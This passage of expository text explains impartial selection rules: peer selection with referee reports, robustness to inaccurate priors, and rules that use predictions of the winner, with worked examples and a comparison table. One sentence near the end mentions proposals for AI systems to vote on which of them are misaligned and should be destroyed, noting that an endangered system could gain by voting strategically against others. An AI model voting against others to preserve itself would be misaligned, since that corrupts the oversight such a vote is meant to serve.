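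In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) develop this rule for groups whose members also care about which of the others wins. The organiser counts only reports from people who are neutral towards the person being reported on, and so must know who is friends or enemies with whom. The rule always finds a deserving person if, for every two agents, there is a third who is neutral towards both. They also show that no truthful rule can always pick a deserving person if the organiser knows nothing about these relationships.

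### Letting people speak for themselves

All of these rules ignore what people report about themselves. The side bets in correlated auctions used one bidder's report to check another's, and an organiser without money can do something similar by adjusting people's chances of winning. This requires accepting the weaker honesty guarantee, in which telling the truth is best only on average under the prior.

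Suppose two agents compete for a prize. Each deserves it with probability 1/2, independently, and knows only whether they deserve it themselves. A referee's report on each agent is right 80 per cent of the time. A truthful rule cannot use the agents' claims, so the organiser's best option is to give the prize to the agent with the better report and flip a coin when the reports are the same. When exactly one agent is deserving, that agent wins 80 per cent of the time.

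Now let the agents' claims settle cases in which the referee's reports agree:

- If both reports are good and only one agent claims to be deserving, that agent wins.
- If both reports are bad and only one agent claims to be deserving, the other wins with probability 5/8.
- If the claims are the same, the organiser flips a coin.

An undeserving agent who claims to be deserving raises their chance of winning by 1/2 when both reports are good, which happens a tenth of the time. The claim lowers that chance by 1/8 when both reports are bad, which happens four tenths of the time. The two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing by lying. A deserving agent expects good reports, so they do better by claiming to be deserving. When exactly one agent is deserving, that agent now wins 86 per cent of the time.

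*Selecting a Winner with External Referees* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2023) finds such a gap between the best truthful rule and the best rule under which honesty is optimal on average. In the optimal rule, the planner shortlists agents with good referee reports and breaks ties among them using their own reports.

The improvement depends on the prior being accurate. If the referee is right only 75 per cent of the time and the organiser keeps the same rule, undeserving agents gain by lying. Under an impartial rule, overestimating the referee's accuracy can lead to a worse choice but gives nobody a reason to lie.

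### How accurate the prior must be

Rough estimates of the prior are enough for a mechanism that always selects the same winner, but Caragiannis and colleagues suspect that AVD needs a much more accurate prior to achieve its bound of order ln² n.

AVD seems more tolerant than that in the a priori popularity model, because a poor default matters only when the result is close. The chance of a tie is of order √(ln n/n), so even a default whose expected count is √(n ln n) below the best adds only order ln n to the estimated gap.

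AVD is much more sensitive to the assumption that candidates' totals are independent. Suppose the two leading candidates in one election in ten are co-authors who receive exactly the same votes. AVD loses about 180 nominations in each such election, which adds about 18 to the average gap even if the organiser knows every candidate's popularity exactly. Breaking ties in a fixed order would remove most of this loss.

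As with posted prices, a general bound covers all kinds of error in the prior. If the prior's probability for every event is within δ of the true one, the expected gap is at most δn larger than its value under the prior. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, δn is 10 nominations, which is more than AVD's estimated gap of 7 but small compared with the gap of 193 for a fixed winner.

### Guessing the winner instead of the votes

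An organiser who distrusts every prior may still have a guess at who will be most popular. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano and colleagues judge a rule by two fractions of the highest count. Consistency is the fraction the winner is guaranteed on average when the guess is right, and robustness is the fraction guaranteed on average whether or not the guess is right.

The rule described earlier gives the predicted favourite the number 3/4 in the calling order and everyone else a random number. The favourite's number can instead be any ρ between 1/2 and 1. If the prediction is right, a fraction ρ of the favourite's nominations count on average, so the consistency is ρ.

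If the guess is wrong, each of the top person's nominators other than the favourite comes before the top person with probability 1/2. The favourite does so with probability 1 − ρ, which is at most 1/2. On average, at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the top person's nominations therefore count, so the robustness is 1 − ρ.

No impartial rule has a better trade-off, and two people are again enough to prove it. Suppose the organiser predicts Clara, and she and David nominate each other. If Clara withdraws her vote, she has the only nomination and the prediction is right, so her chance of winning must be at least the consistency. If David withdraws his vote instead, the prediction is wrong and his chance must be at least the robustness. Neither withdrawal affects the voter's own chance, so both minimums also hold when the two nominate each other. Their chances add up to at most 1, so the consistency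 and robustness do too.

The trade-off is milder when everyone must cast exactly one vote. The organiser can then call the favourite last, so that all votes for the favourite count. This order ignores the favourite's own vote, but that is only one vote. A correct guess yields the highest count, and a wrong guess yields at least half of it. If the top person has an even number Δ of votes, the exact guarantee for a wrong guess is (3Δ − 2)/(4Δ). This is 1/2 for two votes and 0.7 for ten, and it approaches 3/4 as Δ grows.

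| What the organiser does | Guess right | Guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of nominations, always choose the favourite | 1 | 0 |
| Any number of nominations, call the favourite at ρ | ρ | 1 − ρ |
| One vote each, call everyone in random order | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One vote each, call the favourite last | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any number of nominations, up to two winners | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the organiser guesses two favourites, and the benchmark is the combined number of nominations for the two most-nominated people. The rule needs no lottery. The organiser puts the two favourites at opposite ends of a fixed order and runs the permutation rule once in each direction.

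Cembrano and colleagues also mention proposals to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed, where a system at risk could gain by voting against others.

A guess contains much less information than a prior, because it identifies a person but not how likely that person is to lead or by how much. A rule's consistency guarantee holds for every set of votes in which the guess is right, and its robustness guarantee holds for all votes. A guarantee under a prior, however, holds only on average and, as Cembrano and colleagues point out, does not limit the loss if the prior is wrong.

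This protection lowers the guarantee when the prior is right. In the election with 10,000 voters and equal popularities, a guess at who has the most nominations will almost certainly be wrong, but the person named still gets about 5,000, against a highest count of 5,193. Calling that person at ρ = 3/4 guarantees three quarters of their count, or about 3,750. A fixed winner gets about 5,000, and AVD gets about 5,186. If the guess names someone whom nobody nominates, the fixed winner gets nothing, while the permutation rule still guarantees a quarter of the highest count, or about 1,300.
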